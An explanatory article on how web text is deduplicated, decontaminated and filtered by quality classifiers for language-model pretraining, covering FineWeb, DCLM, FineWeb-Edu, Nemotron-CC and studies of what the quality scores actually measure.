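FineWeb uses five-word shingles and 112 hash functions, split into 14 bands of 8. For two pages with a similarity of 0.70, a given band matches with probability 0.70^8 = 0.058, so the probability *P* that at least one band matches is 1 − 0.942^14, or 56 percent. At a similarity of 0.85, a given band matches with probability 0.272, and *P* rises to 98.8 percent. At 0.50, *P* is 5 percent.

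More hash functions make the cut-off sharper. RefinedWeb used 9,000, in 450 bands of 20, which lowers the chance of a match at 0.70 similarity to 30 percent and makes a match at 0.85 practically certain. Penedo and colleagues preferred to save computation and accept more mistakes near the cut-off. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C don't match directly. The program then keeps one page from the cluster at random.

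MinHash misses pages built from a template. A site may have a salary calculator for every American state, with the same sentences around different numbers, and each changed number alters up to five shingles. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues therefore compared embeddings as well. Each close match adds penalty points to a page, 8 for a similarity of at least 0.99 and fewer for lower ones. The program deletes the page only when the total passes 10, so one match is never enough. This points system cut false alarms among the closest matches from 37.5 to 28 percent.

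### One crawl at a time or all at once

FineWeb's developers started with 96 Common Crawl archives. Their base pipeline removed adult sites with a blocklist of addresses, extracted text with trafilatura, kept pages with an English score of at least 0.65 and applied Gopher's rules. This left 36 trillion tokens.

They first removed near-copies across all the archives, working from the newest to the oldest, which left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained with the duplicates left in. They then examined an archive from 2013 that had lost about 90 percent of its text. They trained one model on the remaining 31 billion tokens and another on the removed text, after removing duplicates within it. The second model did better. The remaining pages had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because good pages tend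 to stay online and turn up again in later crawls, while much of the junk is unique.

Removing duplicates within each archive separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced clearly better models. A page could still appear up to 96 times, once per archive, which gave long-lived pages extra weight. Applying the three new rules and some of C4's, but not its punctuation rule, reduced FineWeb to 15 trillion tokens.

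Later developers have mostly gone back to removing duplicates across the whole collection, but many now decide separately how often to repeat a page. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues counted each page's copies before removing them, then checked how often their rules rejected pages with a given number of copies. In French, the rules most often rejected pages with no copies and pages with extremely many. Pages in the group rejected least often appear ten times in the final data, and those in groups rejected more often than average appear once. Olmo 3's developers instead repeated pages according to a quality score.

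### Removing benchmark text

Benchmark questions often end up in web crawls, because their makers take them from web pages or post them online. A model trained on the answers can repeat them, and its score then overstates its ability. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of test items, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and found between 2 and 54 percent of the items, depending on the benchmark. For XSum, a test of summarizing news, C4 contained 15 percent of the reference summaries.

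Developers usually look for long runs of words that a training document shares with a benchmark. Marin's pipeline drops every document with an exact 13-word match, as Held (2026) explains in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*. This filter removed 13.66 billion tokens, or about 0.05 percent of the starting amount. It also removes documents that only quote the same famous passage as a benchmark.

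The method misses reworded questions. The question "Why does bread dough rise when a baker adds yeast and leaves it in a warm place?" has 17 words and therefore five runs of 13, all of which include "adds". A page that has "uses" instead passes the check. So do translations, questions of fewer than 13 words and pages that give the answer in other words.

Gopher's developers also used 13-word runs but compared whole documents, removing those with a similarity above 0.8 to a test document. This finds a copied article but misses a 50-word quiz question on a 2,000-word page, because the similarity is at most 0.02. They also acknowledged that some of their test sets appeared only after training and may have leaked into the data. OpenAI discovered a bug in GPT-3's filter only after training the model. Retraining would have cost too much, so its researchers estimated the bug's effect on the scores.

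### How much survives

CuraWeb's developers counted the documents left after every step. They started with English pages from Common Crawl archives for 2013 to 2024:

| Step | Documents left (billions) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted pages | 184.9 | 100% |
| Removing exact copies | 41.4 | 22.4% |
| Blocking spam and adult sites | 39.1 | 21.1% |
| Loosened hand-written rules | 34.2 | 18.5% |
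| Dropping pages with low model scores for writing, coherence, completeness or safety | 23.2 | 12.5% |
| Removing near-copies with MinHash | 7.97 | 4.3% |
| Removing near-copies with embeddings | 6.42 | 3.5% |

Duplicates account for about 90 percent of the discarded documents, partly because the team removed exact copies first. Many of those copies were probably junk that the rules would have removed. RefinedWeb applied stricter rules before looking for duplicates, and those rules alone removed about half of its extracted documents.

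## How quality classifiers for text are built

Rules and duplicate removal leave billions of readable pages, but a rule about punctuation can't distinguish a helpful answer from a fluent advertisement. Developers use quality classifiers to make that distinction. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), most of these classifiers learn to tell a reference set from ordinary web pages. They differ mainly in their reference sets, and so in whose judgment they reproduce.

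### Resemblance to Wikipedia

An early design did without a contrasting pile. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, a project at Facebook, trained a small language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages and measured how well it predicted the text of a web page. It was a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it by counting how often such sequences occur. The score is called perplexity:

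*perplexity* = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigned to token *i*. A four-token phrase with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01 has a perplexity of 10, the same as if every token had been one of ten equally likely options. If a slang word lowers the last probability to 0.0001, the perplexity rises to about 32. A low perplexity means that a page reads like Wikipedia.

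Wenzek and colleagues sorted each language's pages by perplexity into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. Each language had its own cut-offs because the models weren't equally good; the English one was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one. To test the sorting, the team trained word embeddings on each part and used them to complete analogies, such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to ...". In English, accuracy was 77.9 percent for embeddings trained on the head, 74.2 percent for the middle and 62.0 percent for the tail. In Polish, the gap between head and tail was about 5 percentage points.

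The head contained journalism and other well-edited prose. The tail contained lists of keywords, but also good text with vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums. Wenzek and colleagues therefore did not delete any text based on its score and let users decide what to filter out.

Later developers were less cautious. According to Nait Saada and colleagues, Meta used Wikipedia as the reference set when filtering Common Crawl for its first LLaMA model, and Google used Wikipedia and books for GLaM and PaLM. These developers used an encyclopedia, written by volunteers under rules about tone and sourcing, as a standard for the rest of the web.

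### Reddit votes and GPT-3

OpenAI relied on a different group of volunteers, Reddit users. For GPT-2, in 2019, it had collected WebText, a dataset of pages they had linked to. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of data filters, quotes the requirement that a link have "received at least 3 karma", Reddit's name for upvotes minus downvotes. A new post starts with one point from its own author, so two more upvotes could be enough. The voters didn't know they were rating pages for a dataset, and they may have upvoted a page because it was informative, because it was funny or because it annoyed people they disliked.

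*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes how these votes shaped a much larger dataset. The developers trained a logistic regression classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of online books from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The classifier adds up a learned weight for each word on a page and converts the sum into a score *s* between 0 and 1. In the acknowledgements, the developers thank those "involved in indexing or upvoting the content".

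GPT-3's developers didn't set a fixed threshold. For each page, a program drew a random number *X* and kept the page if

*X* > 1 − *s*

The number came from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones. A setting called the shape, *α*, controls how rare the large ones are, and OpenAI chose 9. In NumPy, the software library whose function the paper gives, the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*)^−*α*. Substituting 1 − *s* for *x* gives the chance that a page survives:

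*P*(kept) = (2 − *s*)^−9

The textbook version of the distribution starts at 1 instead of 0. If the filter used that version, every draw would exceed 1 − *s* for any page scoring above 0, and it would remove almost nothing.

| Score | Chance of survival, shape 9 | Chance of survival, shape 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

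If the fisherman's diary from the first example had a score of 0.27, its chance of being kept would be about 1 in 140. The textbook-style page on vaccines, at 0.93, would still be dropped almost half the time. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that didn't resemble the reference set. It chose a shape parameter of 9 to match the scores the classifier gave to WebText. OpenAI reports that this selection improved the model's predictions on several kinds of text outside the training data.

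Filtering and duplicate removal reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. Reddit votes also influenced GPT-3 more directly, through an enlarged version of WebText that made up less than 4 percent of the tokens OpenAI had gathered but 22 percent of the training mixture. Training went through that text almost three times on average, but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

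OpenAI published neither the classifier nor the data, so others rebuilt them. *The Pile* (2021) describes a copy that used OpenWebText2, a public imitation of WebText, as its reference set. The copy kept 6 percent of Common Crawl pages with a shape parameter of 9 and 24 percent with a shape parameter of 3. *The Pile* uses 3 because that left about as much text as the dataset needed. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) also treats the shape parameter as a setting for how permissive the filter should be.

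### DCLM and the question-and-answer style

*DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called DCLM, compared such designs systematically. It is a competition in which participants build datasets by filtering the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, then train a model with a fixed recipe and run the same tests. The main score averages 22 benchmarks, scaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means no mistakes.

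The researchers first compared several kinds of filter on models with a billion parameters. With only rules and duplicate removal, the model scored 27.5. Keeping pages with low perplexity, under a model of Wikipedia, books and research papers, raised the score to 29.0. Asking a language model whether each page was suitable for training gave 28.6. A classifier made with fastText, a simple and very fast program, gave the highest score, 30.2. The team also split the pages into five groups by PageRank, which ranks pages by the links pointing to them, and every group did worse than a random sample of all the pages. Common Crawl ranks domains by a related measure to avoid spam, but among pages that have already passed the rules, popularity with other sites seems to indicate little about their value for training.

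FastText learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighboring words. To score a page, it averages these lists and computes a weighted sum *z* of the result. The score is then

*s* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*)

so a *z* of 2 gives 0.88 and a *z* of −2 gives 0.12. The program ignores word order beyond neighboring pairs. Including the pairs raised the benchmark score by one point compared with single words alone.

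DCLM used a new reference set of 200,000 texts. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions with answers. The other half came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers paired each question with its top-voted answer if the answer had at least five points and the question had at least three comments. If two answers tied, they took the longer one. Reddit users were again acting as raters without knowing it, but this time they had voted on explanations instead of links. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the resulting standard is based on questions and instructions, which are quite unlike encyclopedias or books.

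The team then tested reference sets and thresholds on models with seven billion parameters. MMLU, in the last column, is a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so guessing yields about 25 percent.

| Reference set | Share of pages kept | Main score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | all | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
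| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |

Classifiers built with the three older reference sets led to lower main scores than using no classifier. Even with the new set, most of the gain disappeared when the researchers kept 20 percent of the pages instead of 10. Most of the MMLU figures are too close to random guessing to mean much. With better training settings, though, the same classifier raised MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3 percent and the main score from 39.7 to 44.1.

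The classifier's learned weights reflect where its reference set came from. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a page's score most, including "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally," and "assistant.", along with "Edit:" and "ELI5", which are typical of Reddit. The bread thread would probably score well, since its title starts with "Why" and someone answers at length.

For the final dataset, the team kept the top 10 percent of pages by score, which came to 3.8 trillion tokens. After adding code and mathematics, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, and it scored 63.7 percent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 66.2 percent.

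### FineWeb-Edu and grades from a language model

Hugging Face's team built a second influential filter at about the same time, without any reference set of existing texts. Penedo and colleagues wrote a description of a good page and had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from FineWeb by it. Meta and Microsoft had used similar methods for the private training data of Llama 3 and Phi-3, but nobody had published a test on this scale. The prompt asks for the page's value in teaching "from primary school to grade school levels" and awards up to five points, one at a time:

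| Point | What the page needs |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| Second | Material relevant to education, though it may be superficial or badly organized |
| Third | Key concepts from school curricula, presented coherently, if not completely |
| Fourth | Clear and substantial teaching material, similar to a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant content |
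| Fifth | Outstanding teaching material with detailed reasoning, easy to follow and free of anything unrelated |

Llama 3 had to justify each grade in at most 100 words and then give the total. Adding points worked better than asking for a single rating. The team aimed at schoolchildren because otherwise the model tended to favor highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

The bread thread would easily earn the first point and probably the second. The third might depend on whether the answer explains that yeast produces carbon dioxide, which is taught in school biology, or just recommends fresh yeast. An entry from the fisherman's diary would get 0 or 1, even if it were well written.

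Grading all of FineWeb with Llama 3 would have been far too expensive, so the team trained a simpler model to predict its grades. They used 410,000 of the graded pages to fit a linear regression that predicts a page's grade from its embedding. It works like the simple scoring model with weights of 0.9 and 0.3, but with many more weights. The team rounded the predicted grades and kept pages with a grade of at least 3, so a page at 2.6 was kept but one at 2.4 was removed. On the remaining 50,000 graded pages, the regression's decisions had an F1 score of 82 percent measured against Llama 3's, which is good but far from perfect agreement.

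The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9 percent. The team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent and on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. A threshold stricter than 3 would have lowered scores more on other benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, so the team chose 3 as a compromise. The filter also increased the share of text about education and history and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel.

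Even with the imitation model, scoring FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia chips designed for AI. That is equivalent to running 100 of them for two and a half days. For that reason, *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) went back to fastText, which runs on ordinary processors.

The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters are hard to rank because the gap between them depends on how answers are scored. In one comparison of seven-billion-parameter models in *DataComp-LM*, the model trained on DCLM's data scored close to 10 points higher on MMLU than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu when scoring used only the probability of each answer's letter. The two models did about equally well when scoring used the probability of the whole answer text.

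### Combining several classifiers

The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters each discard about 90 percent of the text they score, and what remains includes many near-copies. Without the near-copies, DCLM has about 1 trillion tokens and FineWeb-Edu about 0.2 trillion, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion. A developer with enough computing power to train on that many tokens would have to repeat the same pages many times, and repetition helps less after about four rounds.

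Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, therefore looked for good pages that a single classifier would miss. The team, at Nvidia, used three:

- DCLM's fastText classifier
- a classifier of the FineWeb-Edu type, with grades from Mistral 8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral
- a second one of that type, with grades from Nvidia's own Nemotron-340B

Each classifier ranked all the pages and sorted them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. The team then gave each page the highest of its three numbers, so a page needed a high number from only one classifier to get a high final score. A page placed in groups 6, 11 and 19, for example, got a 19.

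The top group would have held 5 percent of the pages if the three classifiers had agreed completely, and 15 percent if their choices had not overlapped at all. It held 12.6 percent of the tokens. Tokens and pages aren't quite the same measure, but the classifiers evidently disagreed about most of the best pages.

Su and colleagues didn't assume that a higher number meant better training data. They took a partly trained model with eight billion parameters and continued its training separately with each group of pages, using 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from that group. Average results on nine benchmarks then determined how they merged the 20 groups into five quality levels:

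| Quality level | Groups | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9.2% |

The team also exempted high-scoring pages from hand-written rules. In a test on 13 crawls, the usual rules and a perplexity filter had removed 18 percent of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated 3 or higher.

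Nvidia's Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are original text and 1.9 trillion are text that a model rewrote. Su and colleagues trained models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, 73 percent of them from the dataset under test. The model trained on the full Nemotron-CC scored 53.0 percent on MMLU and the one trained on DCLM scored 53.4, so Nemotron-CC offered four times as much distinct original text as DCLM with almost no loss in accuracy. A model trained on a subset of 1.1 trillion tokens scored 59.0 percent, 5.6 points above DCLM. Nearly half of that subset was synthetic, including many questions and answers, so the classifiers don't account for all of the gain.

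The larger supply also let the team train for longer. After training on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, its model scored 70.3 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.3 percent for the Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Across ten benchmarks, its average advantage was only half a point.

*FLUX* (2026) describes a simpler combination. A page stays if it passes either DCLM's classifier or BETR, a classifier that looks for pages resembling benchmark questions. The developers tried several pairs of thresholds on 100 billion tokens from a late 2025 crawl and chose 0.025 for DCLM and 0.76 for BETR, which kept 27 percent of the tokens. This pair had the best average benchmark score, but it led the others by less than half a point. At least 73 percent of the tokens were on pages that scored below 0.025 on DCLM's classifier, so that threshold is much stricter than it looks. Raw scores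 from different classifiers therefore can't be compared, which is one reason developers often set thresholds by rank.

### Several scores for each page

A single quality score doesn't separate how well a page is written from how informative it is. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 500,000 pages on nine qualities: writing, coherence, completeness, logic, safety, knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model to predict all nine labels at once and to assign each page to one of 105 topics.

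Some of the nine scores are largely independent, as the researchers describe them, but others overlap considerably. The correlation between writing and practical helpfulness was 0.01, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, while the correlation between writing and coherence was 0.69.

Li and colleagues first used four of the scores to remove bad pages, which made up about a third of the pages that had passed the rules. They didn't require knowledge or educational value at this stage, so a well-written travel story could stay.

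After removing duplicates, the team used the scores again to decide which pages to sample. They combined the scores for writing quality with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. They added up the scores for content, so a page could make up for modest reasoning with a lot of specialist knowledge. Another score favored variety of subject matter. The team then raised the combined score to a power to make the best pages more likely to be chosen. If the power were 3, a page with twice the score of another would be eight times as likely to be chosen. As with GPT-3's rule, weaker pages could still be chosen.

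CuraWeb has 2 trillion tokens. Models with three billion parameters trained on it did 1.8 percent better on average than models trained on the leading alternatives, including DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. That improvement reflects the entire process, including looser rules and an extra search for duplicates, so it is unknown how much of it came from the nine scores.

### Classifiers for other languages

DCLM's classifier and FineWeb-Edu's work only on English. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built a separate classifier for each of 20 languages and used them to make FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered version of FineWeb2. They needed reference texts that existed in many languages, and chose five sources:

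- translated MMLU questions
- questions from academic and professional exams in 44 languages
- conversations from OpenAssistant, partly written by people and partly by models
- instructions and answers that people had written for a project called Aya
- a much larger Aya collection, generated from templates and models

Each classifier was trained on up to 80,000 of these texts and the same number of random web pages. The researchers tried two types of classifier, fastText and a small neural network that took multilingual embeddings as input. They also tried a method without a trained classifier, which scored each page by its similarity to the closest of 8,192 reference texts. The embedding model processed only the first 512 tokens of a page, so scores based on its embeddings reflected only the opening of a long article.

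Billion-parameter models trained on the filtered data needed as little as 15 percent of the usual training tokens to match the MMLU score of models trained on unfiltered FineWeb2. The filter has an advantage on MMLU because its reference set included MMLU questions. The models also improved on other benchmarks, and the team checked separately for leaked test questions.

Many languages have too few good reference texts to train a classifier of their own. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one classifier on many languages together. In Spanish, models trained on the text it selected averaged 38.6 percent across benchmarks, compared with 37.5 percent for a Spanish-only classifier and 36.4 percent with no filter. The multilingual classifier was also slightly ahead in Chinese.

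The most surprising result was that a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as the French classifier did, with a correlation of 0.88, and a model trained on its selection had a higher average accuracy. A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan reached a correlation of only 0.71. Turki and colleagues suggest that grammar specific to those languages interfered. But the two classifiers also had different reference sets, which could explain the gap just as well.

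The researchers couldn't determine whether such classifiers recognize good content in any language or only the format of exam questions and chatbot answers, which looks much the same in Danish and French. They also made the contrast harder by replacing random web pages with pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the middle and the top quarter, which are often fluent but not very useful. This helped in French and Spanish.

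A later paper by the same group, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that doesn't need reference texts in each language. The researchers took a random 0.1% of the pages in FineWeb2's 100 largest languages, about 5 million in total, and translated them into English with Alibaba's Qwen3. They scored the translations with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, then trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages.

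A page in Swahili can now get a FineWeb-Edu score. The score comes from a network trained to reproduce the scores of an English classifier, which was itself trained to reproduce Llama 3's answers to a prompt about American school levels. Language models with one, three and eight billion parameters performed about as well when trained on pages selected with this network as on pages selected by earlier multilingual filters, and the researchers found no loss on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. A version of the network trained only on English pages worked nearly as well.

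The evidence from trained models mostly covers English and the 20 largest other languages. Smaller languages have few benchmarks, so the team checked in eight of them whether the network scored synthetic encyclopedia articles above web pages. For languages outside the largest 100, they compared its scores with grades from three large language models given a prompt similar to FineWeb-Edu's. Agreement with those grades means that the network has copied the English standard, but not that the standard selects useful training text in those languages.

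## What quality scores measure and how benchmarks steer them

Nait Saada and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, found that a quality classifier trained on a reference set selects web pages for something slightly different from resemblance to that set, and that this difference helps explain why filtering improves benchmark scores.

### What a classifier ranks by

Suppose a developer trains the classifier on equal numbers of reference texts and web pages. For a given document, let p_good be the probability of drawing it from the reference set and p_web the probability of drawing it from the web. The best possible classifier gives it the score

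*s* = p_good / (p_good + p_web)

With *r* = p_good / p_web, this becomes

*s* = *r* / (1 + *r*)

The score rises whenever *r* rises, so the classifier ranks documents by this ratio. A document can have a high ratio because it's common in the reference set or because it's rare on the web. Two imaginary documents show the effect:

| | p_good | p_web | Ratio *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.50 |
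| Document B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.91 |

Document A is four times as likely as B to appear in the reference set, but B scores much higher. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would discard A, even though A is typical of the texts the developer chose as good. The filter also keeps the web's proportions among the documents that pass, so a kind of text that makes up half the reference set but is very rare online will still be rare in the filtered data.

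Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, using several reference sets and thresholds, then trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science benchmark. But the models' error in predicting the reference set's text fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. If accuracy had improved because the filtered pages were more like the reference set, this error should have kept falling. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and model-written answers, the strictest filters produced models that predicted its text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. Accuracy and prediction improved together only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

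To find the cause, the researchers split another reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the models' error fell steadily on the top-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The classifier had in effect filtered the reference set too, favouring the texts least like ordinary web pages. Comparing embeddings showed that those texts were also closest to ARC-Easy's questions. The researchers suggest that the low-scoring texts are probably of lower quality because they resemble noisy web text, but the low scores may only mean that these texts are less similar to science exam questions.

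Training on filtered data can produce a better model than training on the reference set used to filter it. Most reference sets are too small to train on, so the researchers made a large one from the 20 percent of web pages that scored highest against OpenOrca. They then trained a second classifier with this new set as its reference and kept the top 1 percent of pages. A model trained on those pages reached 53.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50.1 percent for a model trained on the new reference set. Since that set was itself filtered web text, the result may not hold when the reference set is a large library of textbooks.

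They also proposed a definition of quality that doesn't depend on benchmarks, in which a clean dataset is better than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean data predicts the *dirty* data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data. Datasets with different shares of scrambled documents mostly passed this test, since training on less scrambled text usually also helped models predict more scrambled text. Datasets ranked by classifier score failed it, as models trained on average-scoring pages predicted the top 5 percent of pages better than models trained on that top 5 percent, possibly because average pages are more varied. The researchers conclude that classifiers are mainly useful for removing bad pages at scale, and that developers shouldn't use them to pick out a tiny "golden" subset.

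The scores also reflect accidental features of the reference set. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages, so a classifier trained on it scored short pages higher. Removing the shortest texts from OpenOrca did not eliminate this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the web pages used for contrast.

No reference set gave the best results on every benchmark. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), a comparison of ways to prepare training data, reports a similar problem with other quality scores. It tested how well each score predicted a model's results after training on data for fields such as medicine, finance and law. Each score predicted results reasonably well in one or two fields and badly in others. In some cases the correlation was negative, so a developer who followed the score would have chosen the worse data.

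### Wikipedia style and educational value

Because FineWeb-Edu's classifier imitates grades for educational value, it could in principle separate what a page teaches from how it is written. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this by changing only the style. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 rewrite them like Wikipedia articles. The instructions required it to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10 percent of the original length. Three classifiers then scored both versions on the scale from 0 to 5:

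| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, grades from Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, grades from Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 |

One of the originals was a review of a cup of tea. The reviewer had picked the chocolate chips out of the filter and put them in the cup. The rewritten version is headed "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and calls the reviewer "a user". Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, high enough for inclusion in FineWeb-Edu. The score for an invitation to write haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, while the score for a worksheet on binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed.

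At a threshold of 3, about 7 percent of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decisions changed from reject to accept, according to the abstract. The detailed results give 6 percent for that classifier, 5 percent for the Nemotron-graded one and just over 7 percent for the Mixtral-graded one. These are large effects for a filter that keeps only about 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined, including science.

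Rewriting may have changed more than style, because a language model asked to imitate Wikipedia will also tidy up a confused page. A better organized page deserves some extra credit under FineWeb-Edu's grading prompt, but better organization doesn't make a tea review suitable for a primary school. Anyone who wants to get propaganda or advertising into a training dataset could rewrite it in the same way.

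The researchers also asked whether the problem came from the small classifier or from the grades it was trained on. Master's students graded 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's prompt, with three students grading each document. Their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a newer version of the model that produced the original grades.

The 0.77 points don't measure how much Llama overrates web pages in general, because of how the researchers chose these documents. They first picked documents with the largest difference between the classifier's two scores, then sampled these to get an even spread of language-model grades. The sample therefore has far more high grades than ordinary web text, and high grades have more room to fall when someone else checks them. The figure does suggest that the language model also grades higher than people do where style affects the classifier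 most, and that some of the classifier's error comes from the grades it copied. To show that style caused the higher grades, the researchers would have needed a second group of documents whose scores barely changed after rewriting.

### How benchmarks became the standard

To decide which of two filters is better, developers train small models on each candidate dataset and compare their benchmark scores. They chose FineWeb's rules, DCLM's reference set and Nemotron-CC's quality levels this way. Comparing how well the models predict their own training text isn't enough, because some text is easier to predict. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives an example from the open project Marin, where one model had a lower error than another partly because its data included more computer code.

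When filters are compared by benchmark scores, one that selects exam-like text does well, but one that selects good short stories might show no gain because hardly any of the benchmarks test storytelling. Choosing filters this way can therefore shift the training data towards exam-like text, even if nobody decided that it was the best kind of writing.

*Organize the Web* (2025) provides some evidence of this drift. Its researchers sorted web pages by topic and format, then looked for the mixture that gave the best results on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. FineWeb-Edu's filter favors similar topics and formats. When the researchers copied only the filter's proportions, without its page-by-page scores, they still got up to 84 percent of its improvement. Most of the filter's benefit may therefore come from favoring certain topics and formats rather than from judging individual pages. Copying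 the proportions worked considerably worse for DCLM's filter, so its benefit must also depend on differences between pages of the same kind.

Some filters favour the test questions themselves. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gaperon*, their paper on a set of French and English models from Inria, France's national computer science institute. They hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web pages and had four quality classifiers rank them all. The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5 percent. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked the questions high, though less consistently. Both results fit how the classifiers were built, DCLM's from questions and answers and FineWeb-Edu's from grades for teaching material.

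If a developer keeps the top 5 percent of pages and these include every page with leaked test questions, the leaked pages' share of the dataset rises 20 times, for example from one in 100,000 to one in 5,000. Checks for copied runs of words can remove some of these pages, but they miss pages where the questions are reworded.

Godey and colleagues also searched for MMLU questions in the training data of two generations of the Allen Institute's models. They found exact matches for 1 percent of the questions in OLMo 1's data and 24 percent in OLMo 2's, which included web pages filtered with DCLM's classifier. One source was an electrical engineering exam practice website. The 24 percent is a loose estimate because it includes stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" The two datasets also differed in more than their filters.

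It is harder to tell how much the leaks raised scores. OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others. But Gaperon's own model, trained on different data, had the same advantage, so the matched questions may just be easier, or may appear widely on the web.

For their own models, the Inria team built a classifier that rated text on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. It did not noticeably favour the hidden test questions. The models trained on its selection scored below most models of similar size on benchmarks, but a language model used as a judge tended to rate their text higher in both languages. The researchers list several technical choices that, along with the filter, may have lowered the benchmark scores.

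The researchers then continued training on a mixture that deliberately included benchmark test sets. The resulting model, Garlic, scored competitively, including on some benchmarks left out of the mixture, and its writing became only moderately worse. But even when test sets made up 75 percent of the mixture, it did not score far above other open models.

The team had not removed benchmark questions from its ordinary training data either. It expected its model to be compared with closed models, whose data outsiders could not inspect, and with open models whose developers had done little cleaning, so a thorough cleanup might only have lowered its own scores. Benchmark questions can also enter training data by accident. During the last phase of training a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin's developers found GSM8K questions in a reused bundle of data and switched to a cleaner set of mathematics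 texts.

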